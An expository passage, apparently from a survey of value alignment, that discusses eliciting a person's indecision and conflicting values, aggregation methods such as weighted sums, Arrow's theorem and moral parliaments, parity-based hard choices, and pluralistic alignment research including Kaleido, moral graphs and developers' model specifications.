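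If the trolley will hit either a plastic bag or an old sandwich, both totals are 0 and she is indifferent. If it will hit either her mother or a thousand strangers, the totals might be 0.4 for her mother and 0.5 for the strangers. The difference is small (0.1) but the sum is large (0.9), so she is in conflict. A method that keeps only the difference would record both choices as close, but not that the second is terrible.

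Bradley and Terry's formula is such a method. Flanigan and Si prove that their model reduces to this formula when a person can judge every priority one case at a time and both thresholds are zero, meaning she is never undecided. A designer who fits the formula to one person's answers assumes that both conditions hold for her.

Some evidence suggests that people do get stuck when they have to choose. Flanigan and Si searched the transcripts of 20 earlier interviews about kidney allocation, each covering three choices, for signs of indecision such as hedging and self-correction. They found at least one sign in 18 interviews, and in 8 they found signs on two or more choices. One participant had to choose between ten more years for a patient with a dependent and twenty for a patient without, and said, "I wouldn't sleep well after making this decision." Some of the milder signs may only show people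 thinking aloud.

### What forced answers cost

To measure the effect of forcing an answer, Flanigan and Si simulated people with five priorities whose weights were known. In each case a program had to pick one of five candidates, and it learned the weights by asking which of two candidates the simulated person preferred. Whenever that person was undecided, she had to pick one anyway, and the researchers varied how she did it. The table shows how much value the program's later choices lost, as a share of the difference between the best and worst candidates:

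| How the simulated person answered when undecided | Average loss | Loss in the worst case |
|---|---|---|
| Flipped a coin | 0.5% | 21% |
| Followed her most important relevant priority | 1.1% | 17% |
| Picked the candidate most like herself | 2.6% | 39% |

These average losses hardly matter for everyday choices, but the worst cases would matter in a hospital. The errors in the weights were 14–24% of the largest possible error, which would matter if anyone read the weights as a description of the person.

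Letting people say they were undecided made the results much more accurate. In one setting with moderate indecision, the error in the weights after 100 questions was 0.014 out of a possible 2. It was 0.16 when people always had to choose and did so exactly as Bradley and Terry's formula assumes. When the program discarded the undecided answers, as Christiano's team did with pairs of clips that contractors could not compare, the error was 0.34. After 25 questions, the average loss was 0.03% when the program used undecided answers, 1.2% when people had to choose and 1.8% when the program discarded undecided answers.

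An undecided answer is highly informative because it limits the weights from both sides. If a person chooses the safer of two cars over the cheaper one, she gives safety at least a certain weight. If she can't decide, her weight for safety must be close to that minimum. Surprisingly, the program learned about equally fast whether or not people distinguished conflict from indifference, so a single "I can't decide" button may be enough for learning weights. The distinction still matters when the program acts on those weights, because a person who is indifferent will accept either option, while a person in conflict may want to make the decision herself.

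The simulations favour the button in some ways. The simulated people used it honestly, apart from some noise, whereas real people might press it to save effort. The program also picked the most informative questions, and all five priorities were ones that a person can judge case by case. Forced answers worked better when people were undecided about nearly everything, provided that they still chose exactly as the formula assumes.

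### Why people cannot decide

People decline to choose for several reasons. *Indecision Modeling* (McElfresh, Chan and colleagues, 2020) gave two groups 15 choices about which patient should get a kidney. One group had to pick a patient. The other could also choose to flip a coin, and did so in 275 of 930 answers.

People who had to choose between two patients picked the more popular one 83% of the time. In the group that could also flip a coin, the figure was 89% if the designer dropped the coin flips and 77% if each flip counted as half a vote for each patient. If people flipped a coin only when they found the two patients about equal, either method should have matched the forced group's result. These totals pool many people, so they don't show what any one of them would have done if forced.

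Forcing people to choose can hide what they want. Suppose two patients need the same kidney and differ only in that one has three drinks a week and the other has four. McElfresh and colleagues report that people who had to choose overwhelmingly picked the lighter drinker, but that most people flipped a coin when they could. Someone who would rather flip a coin might still pick the lighter drinker every time a designer repeated the forced choice. She would pass any test of consistency, and the system would learn to let one drink a week decide who gets a kidney, which she doesn't want.

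In a second study, people made 40 such choices each, and McElfresh and colleagues fitted models of indecision to each person's answers. The models share the assumption that she has a single value function and differ in what makes her flip a coin:

| She flips a coin when | People this model fitted best, out of 106 |
|---|---|
| the patients are nearly equal in value | 29 |
| both patients are strong candidates | 22 |
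| one patient is much better than the other | 11 |
| both patients are weak candidates | 8 |
| neither patient is better on every feature | 0 |

For the other 36 people, a neural network or another general-purpose model did best. The researchers fitted the models to only 20 answers per person and tested them on the other 20, and most of the models predicted about equally well, so the result for any one person is weak evidence. Taken together, the results do suggest that people have different reasons for their choices. The last row also shows that people seem to settle many conflicts between their values without trouble, which counts against the idea that they get stuck whenever their values conflict.

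McElfresh and colleagues point out that people who choose to flip a coin between two patients may do so because they consider it fair, in which case they have a definite preference for a lottery. A designer can distinguish this preference from indecision by offering "flip a coin" and "I can't decide" as separate answers.

### Asking for the priorties directly

Flanigan and Si suggest that designers stop trying to infer everything from comparisons and use them only to estimate how much weight each of a person's priorities has. The designer would first ask the person to describe in her own words how the system should and should not behave. The person would then answer comparisons and explain her answers. Whenever an explanation revealed a new priority, the designer would add it to her list of priorities and reinterpret her earlier answers.

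One sentence from Olga would be enough to put equality on the list. Finding its weight is harder, because comparisons of single scholarships would still reveal nothing about it. The designer would have to ask her about whole rules, for instance whether she prefers giving one scholarship to each person or both to Ann.

Somebody also has to turn her words into a formula. "Don't harm protected groups disproportionately" could mean that the system should come as close as possible to certain shares, or that it must never exceed a limit. Flanigan and Si recommend keeping several versions of the formula and asking again when the difference would affect a decision. They have not yet tried the method on people. The method's main advantage is that she could read the list and correct it, which she could hardly do with the numbers inside a reward model.

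### Weights depend on the scale

Once a person's values are recorded, the designer needs a way to choose between them. For example, Greta's mother is leaving hospital, and Greta's AI system has to reserve her a place in either a nursing home or a flat with a visiting carer. Greta cares about her mother's safety and independence. She scores the nursing home 10 for safety and 0 for independence, and the flat 0 for safety and 6 for independence.

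The commonest method is to multiply each score by a fixed weight and add up the results. Greta says that both values are equally important, so the designer gives them equal weights. What the system then reserves depends on how the designer wrote down the scores:

| How the designer records the scores | Nursing home | Flat | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both values out of 10 | 10 + 0 = 10 | 0 + 6 = 6 | Nursing home |
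| Safety out of 10, independence out of 100 | 10 + 0 = 10 | 0 + 60 = 60 | Flat |
| Each value stretched to run from 0 to 1 | 1 + 0 = 1 | 0 + 1 = 1 | Tie |

Stretching makes the result depend on which options are available, so it is less neutral than it looks. If her mother's old house becomes available and scores 10 for independence and 0 for safety, the flat's stretched score for independence drops from 1 to 0.6. The flat then ranks below the nursing home, although neither has changed.

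"Equally important" therefore means nothing until someone specifies the units. The designer can ask Greta for an exchange rate, such as how much independence she would give up for one more point of safety. If the designer then changes the independence scale from 10 points to 100, the weight on each point must fall to a tenth, and the choice stays the same. Paul could answer such a question at once, since he counts a year of life as worth two new readers, but Greta may not be able to.

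### Strict priority

Under strict priority, Greta only has to name the more important value. If she names safety, the system picks the safest option and considers independence only to break ties. Units no longer matter, since rescaling the scores doesn't change which option is safest.

Under strict priority, the tiniest gain in safety outweighs any loss of independence. Exact ties in safety are rare, so the system would almost never consider independence. Strict priority can also violate continuity, as an absolute prohibition does. Ignoring small differences in safety would soften the rule but could produce cyclic choices, as it did for the doctor who ignored differences of three years or less.

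### Voting among values

The designer could also compare the options two at a time and prefer whichever ranks higher on more of the person's values. This needs no weights or units, but with three values, option A can beat B, B can beat C, and C can beat A.

Kenneth May, a mathematician, asked 62 students to choose between three imaginary marriage partners, two at a time:

| | Intelligence | Looks | Wealth |
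|---|---|---|---|
| X | very intelligent | plain | well off |
| Y | intelligent | very good-looking | poor |
| Z | fairly intelligent | good-looking | rich |

The three partners rank X, Y, Z by intelligence; Y, Z, X by looks; and Z, X, Y by wealth. X is therefore better than Y on two of the three traits, Y is better than Z on two, and Z is better than X on two. Of the 62 students, 17 chose X over Y, Y over Z, and Z over X, as they would if they always picked the partner with more advantages.

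In *Intransitivity, utility, and the aggregation of preference patterns*, May (1954) took such evidence to suggest that utility theory does not even approximately describe individuals' preferences in many economic situations. That is a strong conclusion to draw from a minority of students who chose only once between each pair. Many later studies of gambles suggest that people seldom keep circular preferences when they face the same choices repeatedly. For a designer, the example is a warning about the voting rule more than about people, because a system that used majority voting among values could produce a circular ranking even for someone whose own preferences were never circular.

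### Arrow's theorem inside one person

No cleverer voting rule can avoid the trouble entirely. In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow published a theorem about combining several voters' rankings of three or more options into one. It applies equally well to one person if each of her values takes the place of a voter. Arrow showed that no rule can meet all of these conditions:

- it works for every possible combination of rankings;
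- it always produces a complete and transitive ranking;
- if every value favours one option over another, so does the result;
- the order of two options in the result depends only on how each value ranks those two;
- no single value always gets its way.

Each condition has something to do with fairness or good government when it is applied to a group of people, but some lose their purpose when the values all belong to one person. The ban on a dictator is easier to give up, for example, because nobody is wronged if Greta always puts safety first. Ranking her values in strict priority gives up that ban, but it still describes Greta poorly if she would accept a little more risk for a lot more independence.

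More strangely, giving up the condition about pairs lets a third option change which of two others wins. On her father's birthday, honesty favours telling him at once and kindness favours waiting until the next day. A Borda count gives each option one point, so they tie. If never telling him is added as an option, the order for honesty is at once, next day, never, and the order for kindness is next day, never, at once. Telling him at once then gets 2 points, waiting gets 3, and never telling him gets 1. Adding the third option makes waiting win, even though that option is worse than waiting on both values.

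Arrow's framework also allows only rankings, not information about how much better one option is than another. That makes sense when the voters are different people, whose utility scales have no common unit. But Greta may well be able to compare a gain in safety with a loss of independence, because both matter to her. If she can give an exchange rate, the designer can use it to add up the scores, and the theorem no longer applies.

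If she can't, the system should drop the completeness condition. It would then rank one option above another only when none of her values opposes that ranking, and otherwise leave the pair unranked. This never produces a circular ranking and needs no exchange rate between her values, but it often leaves several options that the system can't choose between.

### A moral parliament

In 2021, the philosophers Toby Newberry and Toby Ord worked out a different kind of vote for people who are unsure which moral theory is true. Such a person imagines a parliament in which each theory has delegates in proportion to how likely she thinks it is to be true. The delegates bargain and then vote. In the version Newberry and Ord favour, an option's chance of winning equals its share of the votes.

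Greta is sure that safety and independence both matter, so her designer would have to assign seats by importance instead. Suppose safety gets 60% of the seats and independence 40%, and the parliament must also decide whether her mother should carry a tracking device. The safety delegates value the nursing home at 10 and the tracker at 1, while the independence delegates value the flat at 6 and doing without the tracker at 10.

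Under simple majority voting, the safety delegates would win both votes. If each option's chance of winning is instead proportional to its votes, and the two sides make no deal, the safety delegates can expect 0.6 × 10 + 0.6 × 1 = 6.6 and the independence delegates 0.4 × 6 + 0.4 × 10 = 6.4. If they agree on the nursing home without the tracker, each side gets 10, so both prefer the deal. They would still prefer it if the designer recorded independence out of 100, because each side compares only its own numbers.

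Bargaining therefore avoids the problem of units, as long as the delegates have something to trade. If the only decision is between the nursing home and the flat, they have nothing to offer each other, and a lottery gives the flat a 40% chance. Greta may not want a lottery to choose her mother's home. Somebody also has to decide how many seats each value gets, which means judging how important each value is.

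### Keeping the undominated options

An option is dominated if another is at least as good on every value and better on at least one. A cautious system could discard the dominated options and show Greta the rest. *AI Agents and Hard Choices* describes a study of liver transplants in which researchers simulated hundreds of rules for how far a donated organ should travel. They identified the rules that couldn't be improved on one measure, such as deaths or equal access across regions, without getting worse on another, and left policymakers to choose among them.

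This method discards too few options because it removes only those that are dominated. Preventing the Holocaust doesn't dominate having a piece of cake, because the cake tastes better, but nobody finds the choice hard. Two undominated options may also be equally good, so the method can't show whether Greta is torn between them or indifferent.

*AI Agents and Hard Choices* therefore suggests giving the system several sets of weights, each a reasonable way for her to balance her values. The system acts only if every set favours the same option. The philosophers Alan Hájek and Wlodek Rabinowicz compare such a person to a jury whose members rank the options differently.

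Suppose Greta considers any weight for safety between 0.3 and 0.5 reasonable, with the rest going to independence and both values scored out of 10. At 0.3 the nursing home scores 3 and the flat 4.2. At 0.5 the nursing home scores 5 and the flat 3. Because the better option depends on the weight, the system reports a hard choice. If the flat's independence score rises from 6 to 7, the improved flat beats the old one at every weight in the range, but whether it beats the nursing home still depends on the weight. This is the pattern in the small-improvement argument, which neither a single value function nor simple ranges of value could reproduce.

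The proposal is only a sketch so far. Greta would have to give a range of reasonable weights, which may be no easier than naming one weight. If the range is too wide, the system will ask her about everything, and if it is too narrow, the system will decide matters that she finds hard.

### Whether any final choice needs a common scale

*The Specification Trap* objects that keeping several options open only postpones the problem. The system must still pick one when it acts, and there are only three ways to do so. It can use hidden weights, which brings back the common scale that the values were supposed to lack. It can choose arbitrarily, in which case its choice no longer expresses the person's values. Or it can ask a human each time, which takes too much human effort.

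Many systems do have hidden weights, but a system doesn't need them in order to choose. A single choice reveals very little about weights. If the system reserves the nursing home, its choice fits a safety weight above 0.375, the point where the two scores are equal, but it could equally have tossed a coin. A series of choices may fit no weights at all. The 17 students in May's circle made every choice he asked for, and no common scale fits their choices.

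The objection to arbitrary choice is also too broad. If Greta's values rule out three homes and leave two, a system that tosses a coin between those two has followed her values as far as they go. Whether that is good enough depends on what is at stake. *AI Agents and Hard Choices* contrasts the choice between holidays in Lisbon and Barcelona, where picking at random is fine, with the choice facing Jean-Paul Sartre's student, who had to either fight the Nazis or stay with his mother. Tossing a coin would seem a failure to take the student's choice seriously.

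Part of the objection still holds, because something other than Greta's recorded values makes the final choice. A designer who hides this behind a weighted sum misrepresents her. *The Specification Trap* places the real danger in "closure", the point at which a specification of someone's values stops changing in response to what happens. On that view, asking Greta both fills a gap in the record and keeps it open to revision.

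### Leaving hard choices to the person

Ruth Chang, who argued that some options are on a par, applies that view to AI design in a workshop draft, *Aligning AI with Human Values* (2025). She notes that machines that advise on a choice now have three possible results: choose one option, choose the other, or toss a coin. She wants to add a fourth, that the choice is hard, in which case the machine would hand the decision to people.

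In Chang's example, a company is choosing between Arun, who is very productive but a poor team player, and Bing, who is less productive but creative and good with colleagues. The machine classes them as on a par. The hiring committee can then commit to productivity as something the firm stands for, in which case the machine raises the weight of productivity just enough to put Arun ahead and uses the new weight for later candidates. The committee can also "drift", choosing Arun for good reasons without taking a stand. The machine then records that Arun got the job but continues to treat such pairs as hard.

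If Greta picks the nursing home, the system shouldn't infer that safety will matter more to her from now on, because she may have settled only this case. The system's designer can ask her which she meant.

Chang thinks the machine may not replace the commitment with a prediction, even a perfect one, because committing to an option gives it a value that it did not have before. Many philosophers would reject that claim, but a designer can still leave the commitment to Greta for the simpler reason that the decision is hers to make. Chang also accepts that the order in which hard cases arrive will affect which later cases the machine treats as hard, because Chang thinks people's values develop that way. This also means that two people who start with identical values could end up with different systems because they faced the cases in a different order.

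The proposal is at an early stage. According to Oxford Faculty of Law's *The Parity Model*, Chang leads a project on it with a British government grant for AI safety. The draft calls the difficulties of building the model considerable.

One difficulty is getting a machine to recognize hard choices. In *Who Gets the Kidney?*, Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues (2025) tested language models released in 2024 and 2025 on choices about which patient should get a kidney. The models rarely expressed indecision, even when they could choose to toss a coin. Across 14 choices without that option, people picked the less popular patient 17% of the time, while most of the models did so less than 5% of the time. Further training on a small number of human decisions made the models express indecision more often, though still not on quite the same choices as people. The study compared the models with a group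 of people, so it doesn't show how well a model could learn which choices make one person hesitate.

### The cost of asking

Chang admits that such machines may be too slow for some uses and suggests that AI is poorly suited to areas full of hard choices anyway. *AI Agents and Hard Choices* replies that people often delegate choices to avoid making them. A self-driving car that handed every hard choice to its driver would be useless and dangerous.

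For a personal assistant, the burden on the user depends mostly on how often the system interrupts. If Greta's system makes fifty decisions a day and flags one in ten as hard, it will interrupt her five times. If it flags half, it will interrupt her twenty-five times, and she will soon start clicking without reading. Her answers would then be as uninformative as Leila's clicks on the left-hand button.

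The designer can reduce the number of questions without pretending that Greta has an exchange rate. The system can toss a coin when little is at stake, apply her earlier commitments to similar cases, and ask her in advance what to do when it can't reach her. Suppose the hospital needs an answer while she is on a plane. If the flat can be cancelled within a week but the nursing home can't, the system could reserve the flat and ask her when she lands.

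## Language models designed for more than one set of values

Greta's designer has to satisfy one person, but companies that train chatbots have users who disagree about abortion, honesty and how to bring up children. Pluralistic alignment means designing AI to represent or serve several sets of values. Researchers developed most of its methods for disagreement between people, so Greta's designer has to check which ones also work for a single person.

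### Three ways to answer one question

*A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes three aims. Suppose someone asks a chatbot, "Should I tell my father his bad test results on his birthday?", and that in a national survey 60% of people would tell him at once, 35% would wait a day, and 5% would never tell him.

| Aim | What the model does | What it answers |
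|---|---|---|
| Overton pluralism | Presents all the reasonable answers | "You could tell him today, because he has a right to know. You could also wait until tomorrow and let him enjoy his birthday." |
| Steerable pluralism | Answers from a perspective somebody has chosen | "Tell him today" if the chosen perspective puts honesty first, and "Wait until tomorrow" if it puts kindness first |
| Distributional pluralism | Gives each answer as often as a certain population does | Over a hundred conversations, "Tell him today" about 60 times, "Wait until tomorrow" about 35 times and "Never tell him" about 5 times |

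The first aim takes its name from the Overton window, the political science term for the range of ideas the public finds acceptable at a given time. Sorensen and colleagues count an answer as reasonable if the evidence for it is suggestive but inconclusive, or if significant parts of the population would agree with it. They suggest finding such answers with a survey and setting a minimum level of support. "Never tell him" stays in the reply if the minimum is 3% but drops out if it is 10%.

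One definition counts an answer as correct if somebody can conclusively verify it or if the overwhelming majority of people from different backgrounds would agree with it. An objectivist would reject the second condition, since nearly everybody could be wrong. It is more plausible as a rule for when a chatbot may give only one answer.

The other two aims also have problems. Steering a model towards a broadly defined group can produce a stereotype of that group. A model that matches the opinions of a population will repeat the harmful ones in proportion to how common they are, and someone has to choose the population.

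An early system pursued the first aim by combining a general language model with several models trained on particular communities, and needed another model to summarise their answers. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) describes training a single small model to give the range of views directly.

### Benchmarks with more than one score

Sorensen and colleagues also propose three kinds of benchmark. One of them, the multi-objective benchmark, reports a separate score for each goal. If one model scores 80 for helpfulness and 60 for harmlessness, and another scores 60 and 80, they tie for first place. A third model scoring 55 and 75 would not tie with them, because the second model beats it on both goals.

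A trade-off steerable benchmark tests whether one model can adjust to different weightings of its goals. Suppose one weighting puts 80% on helpfulness and 20% on harmlessness, and another does the reverse. A model that always scores 70 on both goals gets 70 under each weighting, for a total of 140. A model that can score 80 on whichever goal has more weight and 60 on the other gets 0.8 × 80 + 0.2 × 60 = 76 each time, for a total of 152. Sorensen and colleagues acknowledge that this kind of benchmark is incompatible with incommensurable values, because each weighting sets a rate of exchange between the values.

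The third kind, a jury-pluralistic benchmark, models each member of a jury separately and combines their ratings with an explicit formula. One family of formulas is

w = ((j₁^(1−α) + … + jₙ^(1−α)) / n)^(1/(1−α))

where j₁ to jₙ are the jurors' ratings, and a higher α gives more weight to the least satisfied jurors. Say two jurors give one reply ratings of 9 and 1 and another reply 4 and 4. At α = 0 the formula is the ordinary average, and the first reply wins by 5 to 4. As α approaches 1 the formula becomes the geometric mean, and the second reply wins by 4 to 3. With a very large α only the lowest rating matters, and the second reply wins by 4 to 1. All of this assumes that a 4 means the same to both jurors, which is as doubtful here as it was for the two travellers ranking Cardiff and Bangkok.

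### What training did to the variety of answers

A language model first learns to predict text. If 60% of the people who write about a question take one side, a model that predicts well will produce that side's answer about 60% of the time. Later training rewards whichever answers score highest and does nothing to preserve those proportions.

Sorensen and colleagues tested this on models from the LLaMA, Gemma and GPT-3 families, before and after such training. They measured the distance between the models' answers to international opinion surveys and people's answers, where 0 means the two distributions are identical. After the training, the distance from Americans' answers rose from 0.36 to 0.52 for a Gemma model, from 0.37 to 0.53 for a LLaMA 2 model and from 0.40 to 0.42 for GPT-3. The distance between Japanese and American people's answers was 0.26, so even before the training, these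 three models were further from Americans than Japanese people were.

On a personality questionnaire, the distance fell from 0.60 to 0.44 for GPT-3. Sorensen and colleagues advise caution about this result because they could not confirm that the two GPT-3 models were versions of the same model.

These models are several generations old, and developers have changed their training methods a great deal since, so the figures don't describe chatbots in 2026. The figures also concern only the third aim. A chatbot that lists the same three views every time doesn't vary between conversations, but it may still do very well at Overton pluralism.

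*Whose Alignment?* (2026) compared language models on decisions of the kind organisations make. In one domain, some models were about equally accurate even though their decision processes differed greatly in how closely they followed an organisation's values. Checking only the decisions would therefore not have shown which values a model was applying.

### Listing what is at stake

Sorensen, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Value Kaleidoscope*, introduced Kaleido, a language model that lists the values, rights and duties bearing on a situation. The paper's first example is a conflict within one person, who is considering lying to a friend to protect their feelings and has to weigh honesty against the friend's well-being.

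The researchers began with 1.3 million queries that people had typed into Delphi, the system trained to judge everyday acts, and kept 31,000. For each query, OpenAI's model GPT-4 listed relevant considerations, explained them, and labelled each as supporting the act, opposing it, or either, depending on context, which produced 218,000 considerations in total. Three raters examined each item in a tenth of the data, and all three approved 91% of the considerations and 87% of the labels. The researchers also asked 613 Americans from varied backgrounds to judge a sample, and found no significant differences between demographic groups.

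Kaleido learned from this data. For a new situation, it generates 100 candidates, then discards those with low relevance scores and removes near-duplicates. Its lists change with the details of the situation. For "Leticia kisses Marco" it lists affection and consent, and if Marco is ill, it adds his health. When people compared its lists with GPT-4's for 200 situations, the largest version won 58% of the comparisons overall and 71% on coverage. Length explains part of this, since its lists averaged 8.3 items and GPT-4's averaged 7.0. A smaller version set to produce about 11 items won 86% on coverage.

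The relevance scores are the weakest part of Kaleido. They correlated at only 0.25 to 0.31 with the share of people who considered an item relevant. Kaleido learned relevance from GPT-4's lists, so the score mostly estimates whether GPT-4 would have mentioned the item.

That becomes a problem when Kaleido produces an overall judgment. It multiplies each consideration's relevance by its support for or opposition to the act, and adds up the results. Suppose honesty has a relevance of 0.9 and counts against the lie, while the friend's well-being has a relevance of 0.6 and counts in favour. The total is 60% against and 40% in favour. These weights don't come from the person deciding whether to lie. She can set a weight to zero if she doesn't care about a value, but that won't help her if she cares about both.

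Sorensen and colleagues found that verdicts close to an even split were more common for scenarios that other researchers had classed as ambiguous, and for acts that people considered controversial. A designer could therefore use an even split as a warning, but it could mean either that one person would be torn or that people would disagree while each was quite certain. The split also doesn't measure how much is at stake. Relevance scores of 0.09 and 0.06 give the same 60–40 split as 0.9 and 0.6, so the percentages, unlike Flanigan and Si's two totals, cannot distinguish indifference from conflict.

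Kaleido can thus represent a conflict within one person, but it gives everybody the same list. Agnes's designer could use it as a checklist. She could cross out what doesn't matter to her, add what is missing, and say how much each remaining item matters.

### Values cards and the moral graph

Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024), in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, start with the person instead of the situation. They define a value as a set of things a person pays attention to when choosing and cares about for more than their usefulness. Someone choosing a restaurant for a reunion with an old friend may check that it is open and that it suits an intimate conversation, but only its suitability for conversation is part of a value.

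One approach records each value on a card, because single words are too vague. One card about honesty lists a person's doubts about the claim they are making and the limits of their understanding. Another lists moments when their words clash with an inner sense of truth. Two people who say they value honesty could have different cards in mind, and so could the same person on different days.

The cards then go into a "moral graph", in which arrows point from one value to another that people consider wiser in a given context. Klingefjord and colleagues tried this with 500 Americans, chosen to represent the country by age, sex and politics:

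1. Each participant picked one of three questions that a user might put to a chatbot. A Christian girl was considering an abortion, a parent had a son who refused to do his homework, and somebody wanted to know what weapons the rioters used at the US Capitol on 6 January 2021.
2. GPT-4 interviewed the participant about what the chatbot should consider. If she answered with a slogan such as "Abortion is murder", it asked about choices she had made herself or about someone she admired. It then drafted a card, which she could edit.
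3. GPT-4 wrote stories in which an invented person moved from one participant's value to another's. Participants read three of them and said whether the person had become wiser.
4. If a majority said yes, the researchers added an arrow to the graph.

One value is "wiser" than another in a given context if a person who learns to choose by it no longer needs the other one in that context. The new value may clarify what was important about the old one or balance it against something else.

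The process typically took 15 minutes, and 97% of participants ended up with a card. The graph had 85 values and 100 arrows, with only one small cycle. To find the wisest values, Klingefjord and colleagues used PageRank, an algorithm that ranks web pages by the links that lead to them. If people judge A wiser than B and D wiser than A, the votes for A also raise D's rank. On the question about abortion, "informed autonomy" was the most common value among participants who had considered or had an abortion. It rose in the ranking as more votes came in, but would have slipped slightly under a simple vote count. When participants saw their own value with its neighbours in the graph, 89% thought its position was fair.

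The agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. The 85 values form 3,570 possible pairs, and 100 arrows can link fewer than 3% of them, so cycles had little chance to appear. GPT-4 also wrote every story to make the change look like a plausible gain in wisdom, and a skilful writer might make the opposite change look wise too. Klingefjord and colleagues acknowledge that the model's biases could affect the results and that they don't know how far a convincing story can sway people. Showing some participants stories in favour of the opposite change would help test this.

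The definition of "wiser" describes how one person learns, but the study was mostly about differences between people. Each participant considered one question, and a majority vote decided each arrow, so the graph doesn't show whether anyone held two conflicting values. About 4% of the conflicts between values had no resolution, and the researchers left them out.

A designer could build a small graph for Agnes alone, with one card for honesty and one for kindness. *Full-Stack Alignment*, which develops the approach further, suggests looking for a third value that explains when each of the two should come first. Its example is respect for the people one is talking to, which might settle conflicts between honesty and tact. Agnes might decide that she cares most about letting her father choose when he hears bad news. The system could then ask him in advance. But she might also find that respect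 requires both telling him at once and waiting, in which case the third value would not resolve the conflict.

*Full-Stack Alignment* also proposes "value-stewardship agents", assistants that help a person clarify and pursue her own values. If a user says she wants to live healthily, the assistant might find out whether she means feeling energetic and enjoying exercise, or improving her blood test results. Edelman and colleagues describe this line of research as mostly theoretical so far. One of their open questions is how to tell whether an assistant is helping someone with a moral decision or subtly manipulating her.

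### Treating one person as a population

According to *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026), researchers who evaluate pluralistic models have to say whose judgments define success. The survey lists three possibilities: a whole population, a country or region, or a subgroup. A designer could add a fourth, one person's judgments in different contexts.

The three aims mean something different when applied to one person. An Overton model would present every answer Agnes would find reasonable on some occasion. A steerable model would answer from whichever of her values or roles she chose. *Socially Grounded Agentic AI* (2026) recommends modelling the expectations attached to social roles instead of listing viewpoints. This approach suits a single person well, since Agnes may face different expectations as a daughter and as a nurse.

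The third aim works less well. Viktor chose the impartial answer in all seven questions about public policy and favoured his relatives in all three about family. A model that matched his overall distribution would choose impartially 70% of the time on every topic. It would be right in 70% of policy cases and 30% of family cases, or 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 58% overall. A model that always chose impartially would be right 70% of the time, and one that took the topic into account would be right every time.

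Hanna wanted the impartial answer in all ten cases and misread three. A model that matched the distribution of her answers would reproduce her mistakes. The distribution of Leila's answers depended on which options the designer had put on the left.

The analogy also fails on fairness. If a chatbot ignores the opinion of 30% of a country, those people have grounds to complain, but when Agnes decides that her answer in January was wrong, no one else is overruled. She can examine both answers and reject one for herself as a whole, which no member of a population can do for everyone else.

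Some choices that depart from a person's usual values still show what she wants in that situation. *Rethinking How AI Embeds and Adapts to Human Values* (Tzeng and Dignum, 2025) describes an employee who values transparency but withholds information from a client during negotiations at a manager's request. It points out that people often make such compromises temporarily and later return to their values. A system that learned only from the weeks of negotiation would infer that the employee cared little about transparency, while one that dismissed those weeks as a mistake might send the client the information.

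### What developers tell their models

Developers have to give their models some instructions about contested questions. OpenAI does so in its Model Spec, a public description of how it wants its models to behave. It announced in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (29 October 2026) that it had reorganised the document around five values: being faithful to what people intend, minimising harm, being honest and open, helping people to decide and act for themselves, and taking care.

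OpenAI doesn't want its models to settle moral disputes for their users. *Sharing the latest model spec*, which announced an earlier version of the Model Spec, encouraged thoughtful answers to politically and culturally sensitive questions "without promoting any particular agenda". *Our approach to the model spec* explains that if OpenAI trained models to obey only instructions it considered good for society, it would be "adjudicating morality at a very broad level". Its models instead follow a chain of command, which covers instructions from OpenAI, developers who build products on the models, and users.

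A chain of command can settle a conflict between people by ranking their authority. It helps less when the conflict is within one user, because Agnes's January instruction and March complaint have the same rank. The updated Spec treats instructions as ordinarily the clearest sign of what a person values. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), a new subsection explains how a model should also use conversations, memories and other context to understand a user's intentions and preferences. So a model that remembered the complaint would have reason to doubt the instruction, but would still have to decide what to do on the next birthday.

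Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, finds the new version similar to the old one in philosophy and practice. His main new criticism is that many of the added examples have obvious answers, so they don't teach a model what to do in difficult cases. Agnes's case is difficult because two of the five values, honesty and care, may conflict.

Anthropic asks for similar restraint in the January 2026 version of its constitution for its Claude models. By default, Claude should give balanced information on contested questions and not volunteer its own opinions on the most divisive ones. This applies to questions such as abortion, where informed people disagree because their values differ, and not to questions where the evidence is clear. Anthropic also addresses conflicts among a user's own aims, warning that technology can serve people's short-term impulses at the expense of their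 long-term interests. It accepts reliance on Claude that users would endorse on reflection. That standard resembles an ideal-adviser theory and has the same difficulty when reflection could lead a person to more than one conclusion.

*Full-Stack Alignment* criticises documents of this kind for recording values as plain text. Suppose a model is instructed to be helpful and a student asks it for the answers to a take-home exam. Giving the answers would help the student pass, refusing would help the student learn, and explaining the concepts might do some of both. The word "helpful" doesn't settle which kind of help matters. OpenAI relies on better judgment to handle such gaps, and wants models to understand people's intentions and values well enough to act sensibly when their instructions don't cover a case.

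### Whose values, and who decides

LaCroix (2026), in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, argues that accepting pluralism leaves open the main question of whose values a system should follow and who decides. On his account, a system can be misaligned in three ways. Its objective may be a poor substitute for the real goal, people may be unable to see what it is doing, or the people concerned may want different things. A system can therefore suit the company that built it while harming the people it affects. LaCroix concludes that alignment is a matter of governance that institutions have to keep managing, not a problem that engineers can solve once.

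Iason Gabriel and Geoff Keeling suggest that people who disagree about values may still agree on a fair procedure for choosing them. LaCroix replies that a fair procedure can reduce conflict over authority but leaves the other two kinds of misalignment in place. He also doubts that real institutions can be completely fair, because some participants always have more power and information.

Most participants thought their value had ended up in a fair position in the moral graph, including many whose value didn't win. But the researchers chose the three questions, the meaning of "wiser" and the model that wrote the stories, and participants had no vote on these.

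LaCroix's objection is much weaker when a system acts for one person, because Agnes can decide which of her own values count. But what the system tells her father still affects him, and Agnes cannot speak for him just because the system is hers. The other two kinds of misalignment are also still possible. The system's designer may have turned her values into the wrong formula, and she may never learn what the system wrote while she was at work.

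A more practical worry is that a chatbot that lists many views gives no guidance. Someone who asks whether to tell her father may already know that honesty and kindness both matter. Presenting all sides can also create false balance, by making a fringe view look as respectable as a well-supported one. Sorensen and colleagues suggest that a model could state how much support or certainty each answer has, but add that language models of the time did this poorly. Kaleido's developers tested it for false balance with ten clearly bad and ten clearly good situations. Kaleido produced no considerations in favour of the bad acts or against the good ones. This is encouraging, but the test was small and used only extreme cases.

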